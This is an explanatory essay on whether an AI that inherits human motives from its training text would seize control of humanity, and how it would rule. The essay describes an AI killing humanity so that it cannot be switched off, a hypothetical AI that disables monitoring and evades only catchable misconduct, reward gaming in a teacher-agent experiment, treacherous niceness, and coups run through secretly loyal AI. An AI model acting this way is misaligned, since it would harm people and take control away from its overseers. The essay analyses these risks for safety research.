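# Whether inheriting human motives would make a powerful AI safe, given how humans have used power

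## What is claimed and what is disputed

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do from text that people wrote. Many researchers think these models also pick up something like human motives. If they do, then how people behave, especially when they have power, is evidence about what a very powerful AI would do. Some people find this reassuring because most humans have a conscience, feel for others and have limited ambitions. Others draw the opposite conclusion, since people with unchecked power have so often murdered, tortured and enslaved others.

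The dispute is about a humanlike AI, meaning one whose motives resemble those of people because it learned from human writing or behaviour. (Older writing on AI risk usually warns about an alien AI, whose motives resemble those of no human.) People disagree about whether a humanlike AI would seize power and what it would do with power once it had it. An AI that would never seize power could still misuse power it was given, just as many hereditary kings ruled horribly without having schemed for the throne.

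### Where a model's motives would come from

In pretraining, the first of two stages in training a language model, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that to predict novels and forum arguments accurately, a network has to simulate the characters in them, including what they want. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls these simulated characters personas.

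The second stage, post-training, shapes the predictor into an assistant. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described how this was done for ChatGPT. Paid pairs of people held many thousands of conversations in which one person played the machine and answered politely and helpfully, and the model trained on the results. Then thousands of people ranked possible answers on qualities such as accuracy and politeness, and the system learned a measure of quality from their rankings and used it to improve itself. Russell noted that this last step makes racist remarks and advice on suicide rarer but does not eliminate them. Post-training may therefore only suppress tendencies the model learned in pretraining.

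Russell classed the process as imitation learning, which means training a system to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. People choose their words to serve goals, such as persuading a reader, keeping a job, winning high public office or getting somebody to marry them. Russell expected models to learn such goals as "modes", much as they learn separate languages from mixed text, and expected something in the conversation to switch a mode on. Russell's example was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. One conversation is weak evidence for a general mechanism, and Russell conceded that nobody had a way to find out what objectives a model had formed.

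A goal copied in this way can also end up applying to the system instead of the person it was copied from. A system that learned a candidate's goal of holding office would want to hold office itself, making it the candidate's rival, whereas one that learned a campaign aide's goal would help the candidate get into office.

By January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken up the idea. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, and that post-training is believed to select among these personas more than it installs a new goal. Amodei was arguing against the prediction that any capable AI will inevitably seize power as a means to some single fixed end. He did not promise that AI would be safe, and he allowed that a hunger for power could itself be one of the inherited personas.

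Some writers argue that AI models do not inherit human ambition, even if they reason like humans. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the desire to dominate is typical of creatures that natural selection produced, whereas developers select AI systems for being useful, which produces flattery and submission. The argument covers what training rewards but leaves out what the training text contains. A network that must predict the speeches of ambitious people has to represent ambition somehow. Human sympathy also evolved, so a system that lacks ambition for this reason may lack sympathy as well.

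Anthropic is confident that personas explain an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that this will last, because personas come from pretraining and the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025. Human history becomes a weaker guide to a system's character as more of that character comes from post-training.

### The two arguments

Written out as premises, the reassuring argument goes like this:

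1. A language model gets its motives mainly from human writing, and post-training selects and refines those motives without replacing them.
2. Human motives include inhibitions (aversions to acts such as killing, whether or not anyone would punish them), internalised norms (rules people follow even when nobody would know of a breach), sympathy, and appetites that reach satiation, the point beyond which more of something adds little or nothing to what a person wants.
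3. Because of these motives, few people would seize control of humanity if they could, and most would use such control tolerably if it fell to them.
4. An AI with the same motives would behave as those people would, even with much greater abilities.
5. So a powerful humanlike AI would probably not seize control, and would probably treat people tolerably if it did.

A stronger version of the argument is that a system that gained control of all humanity would no longer be imitating people, because no person has ever done so.

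The pessimist reply starts from the same first premise:

1. A language model gets its motives mainly from human writing.
2. Those motives include ambition, vengefulness, a taste for status and indifference to outsiders.
3. Much of what keeps people decent is sanction, meaning any penalty others can impose for misconduct, from disapproval to removal or death.
4. People with unchecked power, that is, power over others whose holder faces no effective sanction, have often behaved terribly.
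5. A superhuman AI that can be in many places at once, and that nobody can punish, would be less checked than any ruler has been.
6. So a humanlike AI with that much power may well behave terribly.

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold wrote, "Humans are far from reliably human-friendly." They concluded that a superintelligent machine has to be ethically better than people, since one that merely matched us would amplify the worst of us. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a model trained on human text can be expected to absorb the full range of human goals, including self-preservation and power-seeking, and that no developer can foresee every context that might call up a malevolent persona. The danger, it argues, grows when the model is more capable than the people it imitates. The paper also argues that deals between human groups tend to hold while neither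 side can be sure of winning a fight, and that large imbalances of power have generally gone badly for the weaker side.

Both arguments have weaknesses. The reassuring one depends on what people *would* do with an opportunity that almost nobody has had. Few people have tried to conquer the world, but this is little evidence of unwillingness, because for nearly everyone the attempt would have been absurd. Amodei remarks that some historical figures came close. The argument is also about most people, while a developer ends up with one particular character or a handful of them. Amodei compares training to upbringing. Most people raised on "don't harm another person" keep to it, but a fraction do severe harm anyway, and the worry is that training produces a far more powerful version of somebody in that fraction.

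The word "often" in premise 4 is a weak point in the pessimist reply. Rulers are not a random sample of humanity, and people remember the monstrous ones better than the dull ones. The reply, as it stands, also doesn't show that a humanlike AI would seize power, but at most that it would be dangerous if it did.

### Three outcomes

Takeover here means that an AI, a person or a small group seizes control over humanity. What happens after a takeover matters at least as much as whether one occurs, though discussions of AI risk tend to stop at the takeover itself. Human motives might affect the two quite differently. The three outcomes to distinguish are no takeover, takeover followed by tyranny, and takeover followed by extinction.

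The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of the middle case. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach who decides who plays where, with the team's consent, has legitimate power and does not disempower the team. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales treats extinction separately, but notes that many decisions today rest with people who care whether humanity continues, and that disenfranchisement by systems without that concern would remove this safeguard against extinction.

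A humanlike AI might leave part of that safeguard in place. Somebody who enjoys status needs people to look up to them, and even a cruel ruler usually wants subjects. So human motives could make extinction less likely but tyranny more likely, and a reassuring argument about one may not apply to the other. Human motives could also lead to a takeover followed by mild and even generous rule, which the three outcomes leave out. People would then be disenfranchised but otherwise fine. A humanlike AI might still cause extinction, though, because self-preservation is also a human motive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that eliminates humanity without malice, because living humans might one day switch it off.

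### Gyges and Acton

The pessimist reply appears in Plato's *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes its wearer invisible. Gyges gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would end up doing the same things, because people are just only when they cannot safely be unjust. The ring removes the threat of punishment but leaves the person otherwise unchanged, which is close to what the pessimist reply imagines for an AI. Glaucon does not believe the conclusion and wants Socrates to find the flaw in it, which Socrates tries to do for much of the rest of the dialogue. The story is a thought experiment that makes the hypothesis clear but provides no evidence for it.

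The other early source is a letter, preserved in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, that the English historian Lord Acton wrote on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, whose history of the papacy he found far too kind to persecutors. Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The first half describes a tendency, but the popular version, "power corrupts", omits "tends to". Acton was discussing how historians should judge popes and kings. Creighton presumed in their favour, but Acton thought any presumption should be against them and grow with their power, because history's verdict has to make up for "the want of legal responsibility", meaning the absence of sanctions. Acton had read a great deal of history, but he was proposing a moral rule for historians and had not counted cases.

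### Four explanations of abuse

If the pessimists are right that unchecked rulers have often behaved terribly, the implications for an AI depend on why those rulers did so. There are at least four explanations.

The selection argument is that bad people seek power and ruthless people win it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* mentions the coups and poisonings among would-be Roman emperors, and such contests favour those most willing to kill. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people willing to take over the world today are more likely than others to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (cold manipulativeness).

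On the disclosure view, power reveals motives people already had. The clearest example is Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The ring lets him act on his wishes, and nothing in the story suggests that it changes them.

Power changes people who were sincerely decent before they had it. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* describes a revolutionary who honestly believes in replacing a corrupt regime with something better, then becomes corrupt without ever having planned to. The essay attributes this to evolution, arguing that ancestors who exploited power when they got it left more descendants, so people inherit a disposition to do the same that stays dormant until they gain power.

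*Pressure of office.* Holding on to power requires harm, whoever holds it. Acton mentions a report that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. Mary had a claim to Elizabeth's throne and was a standing invitation to plotters, so a queen of quite ordinary temper might have wanted her dead. (Acton did not accept this as an excuse and said he would hang Elizabeth.)

These explanations can all be true. Acton combined two of them when he wrote that great men are "almost always bad men" even when they have only influence, and that authority corrupts them further. The explanations lead to different expectations about AI, so it matters how much of the historical record each one accounts for.

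If selection explains most abuse of power, the record of tyrants is weak evidence about an AI that nobody chose for ambition and that never had to defeat rivals. This is the strongest reason for optimism, but it comes with two cautions. First, developers also select, and observers disagree about which traits this favours. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* sees selection for servility, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* sees commercial and military competition favouring increasingly autonomous agents. Second, asking how an AI would rule assumes that it took over, and AIs that take over are themselves a selected group. Forethought observes that a takeover would suggest the attempt to give the system good values had completely failed.

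The news is much worse if power discloses motives that people already have. If ordinary people share the wishes of Gyges and hold back only because they fear the consequences, a faithful copy of them has those wishes too. A developer would then gain very little by carefully picking a pleasant, average persona.

The claim that power changes people is harder to apply to AI. If the corruption of rulers depends on an evolved response in the brain, a language model may lack it. But the model has read thousands of accounts of leaders who went bad, and if Russell is right about modes, being put in command could trigger that pattern, just as a conversation with a journalist led a chatbot to declare its love for him.

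The last explanation, pressure of office, depends more on the AI's situation than on its character. An AI has a reason to harm humans while they can still shut it down, but it loses that particular reason once nobody can challenge it. On this explanation, the dangerous period is the struggle for control and its aftermath, and a secure AI might be milder than an insecure king.

History and experiments can partly distinguish between the four explanations. Hereditary monarchs did not fight for their thrones, so cruelty among them is evidence that selection is not the whole explanation. So is misconduct by volunteers to whom an experimenter gives power by lot. Theft by ordinary people on a night without police would support disclosure. If secure rulers kill as freely as threatened ones, the pressure of office cannot be the main cause.

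## The argument that an imitator of humans would not seize control

One version of the argument assumes very little about human goodness. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) observe that no human has ever gained control over humanity so complete that everyone else was defenceless, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took that control and then let humanity die out would be such a poor imitation of a human, on both counts, that anyone could tell the difference. All of an imitator's training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from people, so better training should make this outcome less likely.

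The conclusion covers only a takeover that ends in extinction, so it does not rule out tyranny. A system that seized control and kept people alive as subjects would contradict only the first observation, that no human has ever ruled the world. The argument's case against tyranny therefore depends entirely on what follows from that observation.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper rebutting six arguments that an imitator could go wrong. The researcher David Krueger, for example, suggested that a learner might infer the rule "do this as well as possible" from human examples, because it is simpler than "do this as a human would". On this argument, the best way to do almost anything is to take over the world's resources first. Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever worked like that. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is being thorough, which is clearly different from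 taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a hidden component that imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own aims later. Cohen and Hutter answer that this component would do nothing useful during training except approve the output of the part that predicts people, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

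Those disputes are about imitation that fails. For a humanlike AI the harder case is imitation that succeeds.

### Unable or unwilling

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Vasco Grilo's (2024) post of the paper to the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that imitators are probably safe but thought the argument for this was weak. Barnett argued that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so there is "zero data" on what people would do if they could.

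Suppose that *n* people in history had a real opportunity to take control of humanity, that a fraction *w* of people would use such an opportunity, and that an attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The chance that nobody takes control is (1 − *ws*)ⁿ. If ten people had the opportunity and success was certain, this chance is about 35% when one person in ten is willing and about 0.1% when half are. The absence of any world ruler would then favour the lower figure for willingness by a factor of more than 350. But if nobody ever had the opportunity, *n* is zero and the chance is 100% whatever *w* is, so the absence of a world ruler is no evidence about how willing people are. Amodei's remark that some historical figures came close doesn't help the argument, since those people were evidently willing.

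A possible defence of Cohen and Hutter's argument is that an imitator copies what people do, whatever their reasons. If people fail to conquer the world because they don't know how, a faithful imitator would lack the ability too. They use this reply against a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own past outputs as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the plot. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can describe how the character conquers the story's world but cannot write a plan that would work in the real one, and that connecting the character to the internet would not change that. This defence works for a system with roughly human abilities, but it does not support the claim that human motives would restrain an AI with much greater abilities.

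Grilo had other replies to Barnett. People usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would treat a sudden leap in power as something humans don't do. There would probably be many imitators, and inventions have historically spread through the economy, so a single system would be unlikely to gain control over all the others. People also seek power partly because they like praise, and extinction would leave nobody to give it. (Grilo and Barnett disagreed, too, about whether people stop caring about extra wealth once they have a lot.)

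Barnett answered that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it faster, and that some existing humans would plausibly seize it suddenly if they could. Barnett agreed with Grilo about the many imitators, but said they would be safe because they were weak, not because of their motives. That seems right, since rivals who can stop an AI are a sanction, and pessimists already accept that people behave better under sanctions. Grilo also conceded that a random human who suddenly gained control over all humanity would bring a significant risk of tyranny, and argued only that this was very unlikely to happen.

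The reply about praise is stronger because it is about motives, but like the earlier point about status, it is only a reason to expect that an imitator would not cause extinction. Barnett was "pretty confident" that most people would not want extinction, but called this an extrapolation to circumstances that nobody has experienced.

Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people, such as radical environmentalists and jihadists, do want extinction, or at least the deaths of a large part of humanity. Grilo replied that such groups won't train the leading models, and that calling for extinction is very different from being willing to cause it single-handedly. That difference is real, but who trains the model matters less than Grilo suggests, because a respectable company's model also learns from what extremists have written.

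### Situations the data barely cover

An AI far more capable than any person, or one that already runs a country, will face situations that few or no humans have been in. Its behaviour in those situations depends on how it generalises from the examples of human behaviour it learned from.

An idealised imitator could hold many hypotheses about how people act, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it has predicted people so far. One hypothesis is that people keep their promises. Another is that people keep their promises until nobody can punish them, and then do as they like. Both predict the same behaviour wherever punishment is possible, so examples from those situations cannot change their relative weight. If the imitator has seen only such examples, it will enter a situation where nobody can be punished with the same odds between the two hypotheses that it started with.

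Real training data are messier because they include histories and novels about people who had unchecked power. A model's answer to "what would a human do here?" may come from those accounts, and it could be alarming even if accurate. It could also be distorted. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that much of the training text is fiction or raw data and so differs systematically from how people behave. He adds that models do not always generalise as a person would, and that odd prompts can cause them to break their rules.

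Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator would take itself for a character in a takeover story unless somebody arranged it, as the maker of ChaosGPT did by telling the program to destroy humanity. The imitator's examples do come from ordinary humans on Earth, and that explains them better than a takeover story does. But an AI that somebody has put in charge of a country could act like a tyrant without believing it was in a story, because its real situation resembles accounts of rulers more than accounts of shopkeepers. Although human authors cannot write a workable plan for seizing the world, a ruler who is already in place doesn't need one, and any competent novelist can write what a tyrant does next.

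### The limits of pure imitation

Companies do not sell pure imitators, because after pretraining they also use reinforcement learning, which makes a system repeat behaviour whose results are rewarded. The reward can come from people's preferences, as in Russell's account of ChatGPT, or from an automatic test, such as checking the answer to a maths problem. Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term from their argument, because developers train those agents "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Cohen and Hutter consider such agents a serious extinction risk and want regulators to restrict them without burdening imitators.

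Byrnes argued in 2025 that about 99% of a current assistant's competence came from imitating people, and illustrated this with made-up numbers. An untrained network might produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on preferences to 1%, and training on automatically checked answers to 30%. In this example, pretraining raises the probability by 47 factors of ten, and all later training raises it by about two and a half factors of ten.

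Making a behavior hundreds of times more frequent can change what the system usually does. If reinforcement learning can turn a proof that appears once in a thousand attempts into one that appears nearly a third of the time, it can do the same for some rare kind of ruthlessness in the training text, provided that ruthlessness is rewarded.

Byrnes has a similar worry. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a pretrained model's behaviour into genuine niceness, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as grumpiness and incoherence. In internet text, genuine niceness is much more common than the treacherous kind, because people who act nicely are usually not plotting anything. Training on preferences removes most of the grumpiness and incoherence but cannot distinguish genuine from treacherous niceness, so their ratio stays the same. Training on checked answers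 then rewards success by any available means, which Byrnes expects to favour treachery. The proportions are guesses, and part of the evidence for the last step is reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what humans have written, and somebody will build artificial superintelligence (ASI) by another method. If developers do push language models far beyond human knowledge, Byrnes argues, they will have to make the models search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. Byrnes thinks such a search is ruthless by default. For instance, a model searching for ways to keep people happy could choose to drug them. In either case, Cohen and Hutter's argument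 would not cover the superintelligence.

The claim that imitation can teach a model only so much is controversial. In a discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. A human student would spend weeks on the book, and the student's brain would change until sentences about eigenvectors made sense. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed while it reads. It has to work out each new word in a single pass through a limited number of layers, and Byrnes predicts that it would never build anything new on the textbook's ideas. On this view, a model trained to copy people who learn does not gain their ability to keep learning.

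Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. One commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself and read them back, which gives it many more steps of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. People at Anthropic were also more hopeful about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning while in use. According to Transformer's news report *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said it was probably easier than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Even if they are right, a model that learns to surpass people through reinforcement learning is not a pure imitator.

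A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that human inventors look for actions that get results, but their social instincts stop them from being ruthless about it. A model that absorbed similar instincts from human text might keep them as it became better at pursuing goals. Byrnes answered that a long period of self-directed learning would dilute the influence of pretraining, until almost everything came from whatever process selected the new ideas. This disagreement matters more for the reassuring argument than the one about linear algebra, but neither side could point to a system that had gone through such a period.

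### Staying close to an imitator

Developers can try to get the best of both by applying reinforcement learning while penalising the system for drifting away from the pretrained imitator. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the system's behaviour gives, on average, that it came from the new system and not from the imitator. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives what the best possible system looks like under this penalty:

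new probability of an act ∝ imitator's probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets how heavy the penalty is. Suppose the imitator would take some action once in 10,000 times, and the action's reward exceeds every alternative's by 10β. The exponential multiplies the action's weight by about 22,000, which makes it about 69% likely. If the imitator gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the probability stays at zero however large the reward. The method's safety therefore depends on whether the imitator completely rules out what people would never do.

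*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) argues that an idealised imitator generally can't rule out that people would start maximising reward after some event that has never happened. The imitator gives each of its hypotheses about how people act a weight, based on how simple it is and how well it has predicted the data. Any of these hypotheses can be altered by adding the clause "until event E happens, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward". If E has never happened, the original and the altered hypothesis have predicted the data equally well, so the altered one has less weight only because of the extra clause. If that clause takes 20 bits to write down, the altered hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the original's weight.

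Reinforcement learning can exploit that millionth. The system incurs a penalty when it switches to the reward-seeking behaviour, but little afterwards, because the altered hypothesis predicts everything it does from then on. This holds however decent the people in the training data were. More data hardly helps, because it only makes the simplest event that has not yet happened a little more complicated. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

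Cohen and Hutter's first observation, that no human has ever controlled humanity, was meant to show that an imitator wouldn't either. But it also means that controlling humanity would be unprecedented. The penalty constrains a reward-seeking system least when an event is unprecedented and has a very short description, as this one does. The two papers are consistent because one is about pure imitators and the other is about reinforcement learning that starts from one.

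To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The untrained version of Mixtral played the student, and a separate program rewarded the teacher according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Because the turns were short, more of them fit into each conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time.

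The teacher used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and needed little more to keep it up. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

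Acting as a rude teacher is far less serious than seizing control, and the model was weak by current standards. According to the theory, strategies close to the maximum reward tend to be simple. The experiment did not test that step, because silence is simple for other reasons. It did show that a modest departure from an imitator can be a very large departure from the people it imitates.

The same paper proposes a more cautious imitator. It gives each act the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns, and when the hypotheses disagree it may stop and ask a human for help. With high probability, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the actual people. Nobody knew a practical way to compute it, and the paper accepts that it would limit how far a system could surpass humans. Its guarantee also covers only acts that the people it learns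 from would never attempt. Very few people would try to wipe out humanity, so a developer could probably find suitable examples for that, but a great many have tried to rule others by force. To exclude tyranny in the same way, a developer would need people who would refuse to tyrannise even if nobody could stop them, and would have to identify them from their behaviour in a world where others usually could stop them.

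## How capability, copying and freedom from sanctions change what the same motives lead to

Two agents with the same motives can behave very differently if one is much more likely to get away with misconduct. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits an AI's incentive to seize power into four parts. Satisfaction (S) is how much the AI likes its best option that doesn't involve seizing power. Ambition (G) is how much it values the power it would gain. Failure aversion (F) is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and inhibition (I) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. The framework applies only to an AI that makes plans and cares about results far enough ahead for power to be useful.

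Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her satisfaction depends on her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants the money, given that she could spend it only as a fugitive under a false name. Her failure aversion is mostly a fear of arrest, and her inhibition is a reluctance to lie and steal.

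Carlsmith does not turn this into a formula, but a simplified one makes the framework easier to use. If *p* is the chance of success, and all four parts can be measured on one scale, the agent tries to seize power when

pG − (1 − p)F − I > S

The table below uses invented numbers, with G = 30 and F = 100 throughout.

| Chance of success (p) | Inhibition (I) | Satisfaction (S) | Left side | Result |
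|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | −50 | refrains |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | −35 | refrains |
| 0.9 | 15 | 10 | 2 | refrains |
| 0.99 | 15 | 10 | 13.7 | acts |
| 0.99 | 25 | 10 | 3.7 | refrains |
| 0.99 | 15 | 20 | 13.7 | refrains |

With I = 15 and S = 10, the agent acts once its chance of success passes about 96%. Making failure ten times worse raises that threshold to 99.5%. But sanctions work by making failure painful and success less likely, so they can't deter an agent that is certain to succeed. Such an agent acts whenever G is greater than S + I, so only contentment and inhibition can hold it back.

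When an agent has an even chance of success, it holds back just as reliably with no inhibitions as with some. We therefore learn little about how strong people's inhibitions are from how they behave among police, courts and neighbours.

Training can cause the same confusion. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical AI called Alex that sometimes disables monitoring to hide flaws in its work. The developers catch some of this and penalise it in training to strengthen Alex's inhibition, but Alex instead learns to judge its chances of being caught and avoids only the misconduct they could plausibly catch. The essay proposes giving AIs what they want when this takes few resources, which raises S. That can work even when success is certain, as long as the AI's ambition does not also grow.

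### What greater capability changes

A more capable agent is more likely to succeed and has more routes to choose from. Only its inhibition against the route it takes counts. Suppose an AI could take control by killing (I = 60), by blackmail (I = 25) or by gradually buying up the companies people depend on (I = 3), each with a 99% chance of success. It would reject killing and blackmail but buy the companies, because the left side for that route is 25.7, far above its satisfaction of 10. A weaker AI with the same motives would refrain if it could succeed only by killing.

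Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover depends on a superintelligence being able to take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such an AI could ignore the consequences of failure and would probably find some route that its inhibitions allow. Even slight ambition would then be enough to motivate a takeover, provided the AI preferred control to its best alternative.

This kind of ambition doesn't have to be selfish. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI with flawless long-term values would have a similar reason to take over, since control would help it achieve those values. Sympathy, one of the traits that make a humanlike AI seem reassuring, can add to this ambition. If a sympathetic AI could end hunger by taking charge of the world's farms, it would have a motive to do so that a callous AI would lack.

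Matthew Barnett, who also criticised the argument about imitators, is less worried about takeover. Commenting on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an earlier version of the framework, Barnett pointed out that an AI would also suffer losses if it took over the world violently. A war can destroy what the winner hoped to gain. But much of that loss comes from resistance, so it shrinks as the gap in ability between the AI and humans grows.

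### Why human rulers hold back

Rulers who face no election or court still have practical reasons to treat their subjects tolerably. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed people heavily. Most people in his territory apparently still much preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Olson's explanation is that a roving bandit takes everything and leaves, whereas a "stationary bandit" wants something to take next year as well, so he takes only part of what people produce to keep them producing. He also protects them from murder because they pay his taxes.

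Olson calls this stake in the whole country an encompassing interest. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income gains by spending on roads or irrigation until his last dollar raises national income by only three dollars, because he gets one of the three. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The ruler still raises taxes until any further rise would reduce his revenue, and he can spend the proceeds on armies, prestige and conquest.

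This restraint depends on the subjects being worth more to the ruler than they cost. Suppose keeping a worker alive costs 10 a year and the worker produces goods worth 40. The ruler can take up to 30, so he has good reason to keep the worker healthy. If machines can make the same goods for 5, the worker saves the ruler only 5 and still costs 10. For a self-interested AI that could do all the work itself, everyone would cost more to keep alive than their work was worth.

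Olson makes a similar point about hunter-gatherers, who had little reason to keep slaves because captives produced too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding. An AI that didn't need human labour would have no economic reason to enslave people or to feed them. People would also be using land and energy that the AI might want. Their safety would then depend on its sympathy, its inhibitions or its wish for an audience.

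In a more encouraging part of his theory, Olson argues that a ruler who expects a long reign gains from letting his subjects invest, while one who expects to last only a year gains by seizing whatever he can. He suggests this is why subjects could sincerely say "long live the king". An AI does not age and could plan very far ahead, so it would have reason to rule patiently, but only while it still needed human work. People also could not hold it to any promises it had made in the meantime, since an absolute ruler can by definition overrule any judge.

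Most rulers also need supporters. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues present selectorate theory, a mathematical model of what a ruler must do to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support the ruler needs. Suppose a ruler can either divide $1,000 among these supporters or spend it on a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If the ruler needs 10 supporters, each can have $100 and will prefer the money, but if the ruler needs 100, each can have only $10 and will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, both options are worth $20 to each. When the coalition is larger than that, its members prefer the public good, which also benefits everybody outside the coalition.

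The model also explains why a small coalition stays loyal. A supporter who deserts to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. If the ruler needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000, the deserter's chance of a place is only 1%. The ruler can therefore keep supporters loyal without giving them much, and pocket the rest of the money.

An AI with loyal copies of itself to do its work needs no human coalition, so it can stay in power without spending anything on bribes or public goods. In the model, a ruler can use the leftover money for any purpose, so a kind AI might spend it generously, but people have no way to make it do so. Even human leaders seem to provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they hold power, although the size of the coalition matters more, according to Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita's *Political Life Cycles* (2023).

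Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to human plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate or at least stand aside, and coups have failed when too many of them refused. Someone who controlled AI systems that could do their work would need very few human accomplices, particularly if the systems were secretly loyal to that person. An AI acting for itself would also need very few.

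### Copies of one mind

A ruler who depends on people can commit an atrocity only if many of them are willing to take part. Suppose a massacre requires fifty soldiers, and each would independently obey the order with a probability of 90%. The chance that all fifty obey is about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one AI would tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if each were as likely to obey as a soldier, the chance that all fifty obey could be close to 90%. This comparison somewhat overstates how likely soldiers are to prevent a massacre, because they influence one another and a commander can replace those who refuse.

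Copying can also make it harder to get an order carried out. A commander can usually find some people who will do what others won't, but if one copy of an AI would refuse an order, the rest probably would too. Much more then depends on the character the copies share, and on whether anyone can retrain it.

Copying might also change an AI's character. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), considers programs that closely imitate individual human brains, which would at first be as humanlike as any AI could be. Shulman argues that once such minds are easy to copy, competition will favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. A group whose members accept deletion when no longer useful can do things that a group of self-interested people can't. Shulman thinks superorganisms could be more likely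 to override human values, but could also solve problems of global cooperation. The abstract of a later talk by Shulman, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument to AI programs in general and compares the groups to social insects and multicellular organisms.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson treated Carl Shulman's paper as an argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* took Hanson to believe that coordination is too hard for one huge entity to form. The commenter thought both men had overlooked the possibility that something like a monopolies commission would break up such an entity or stop it from forming.

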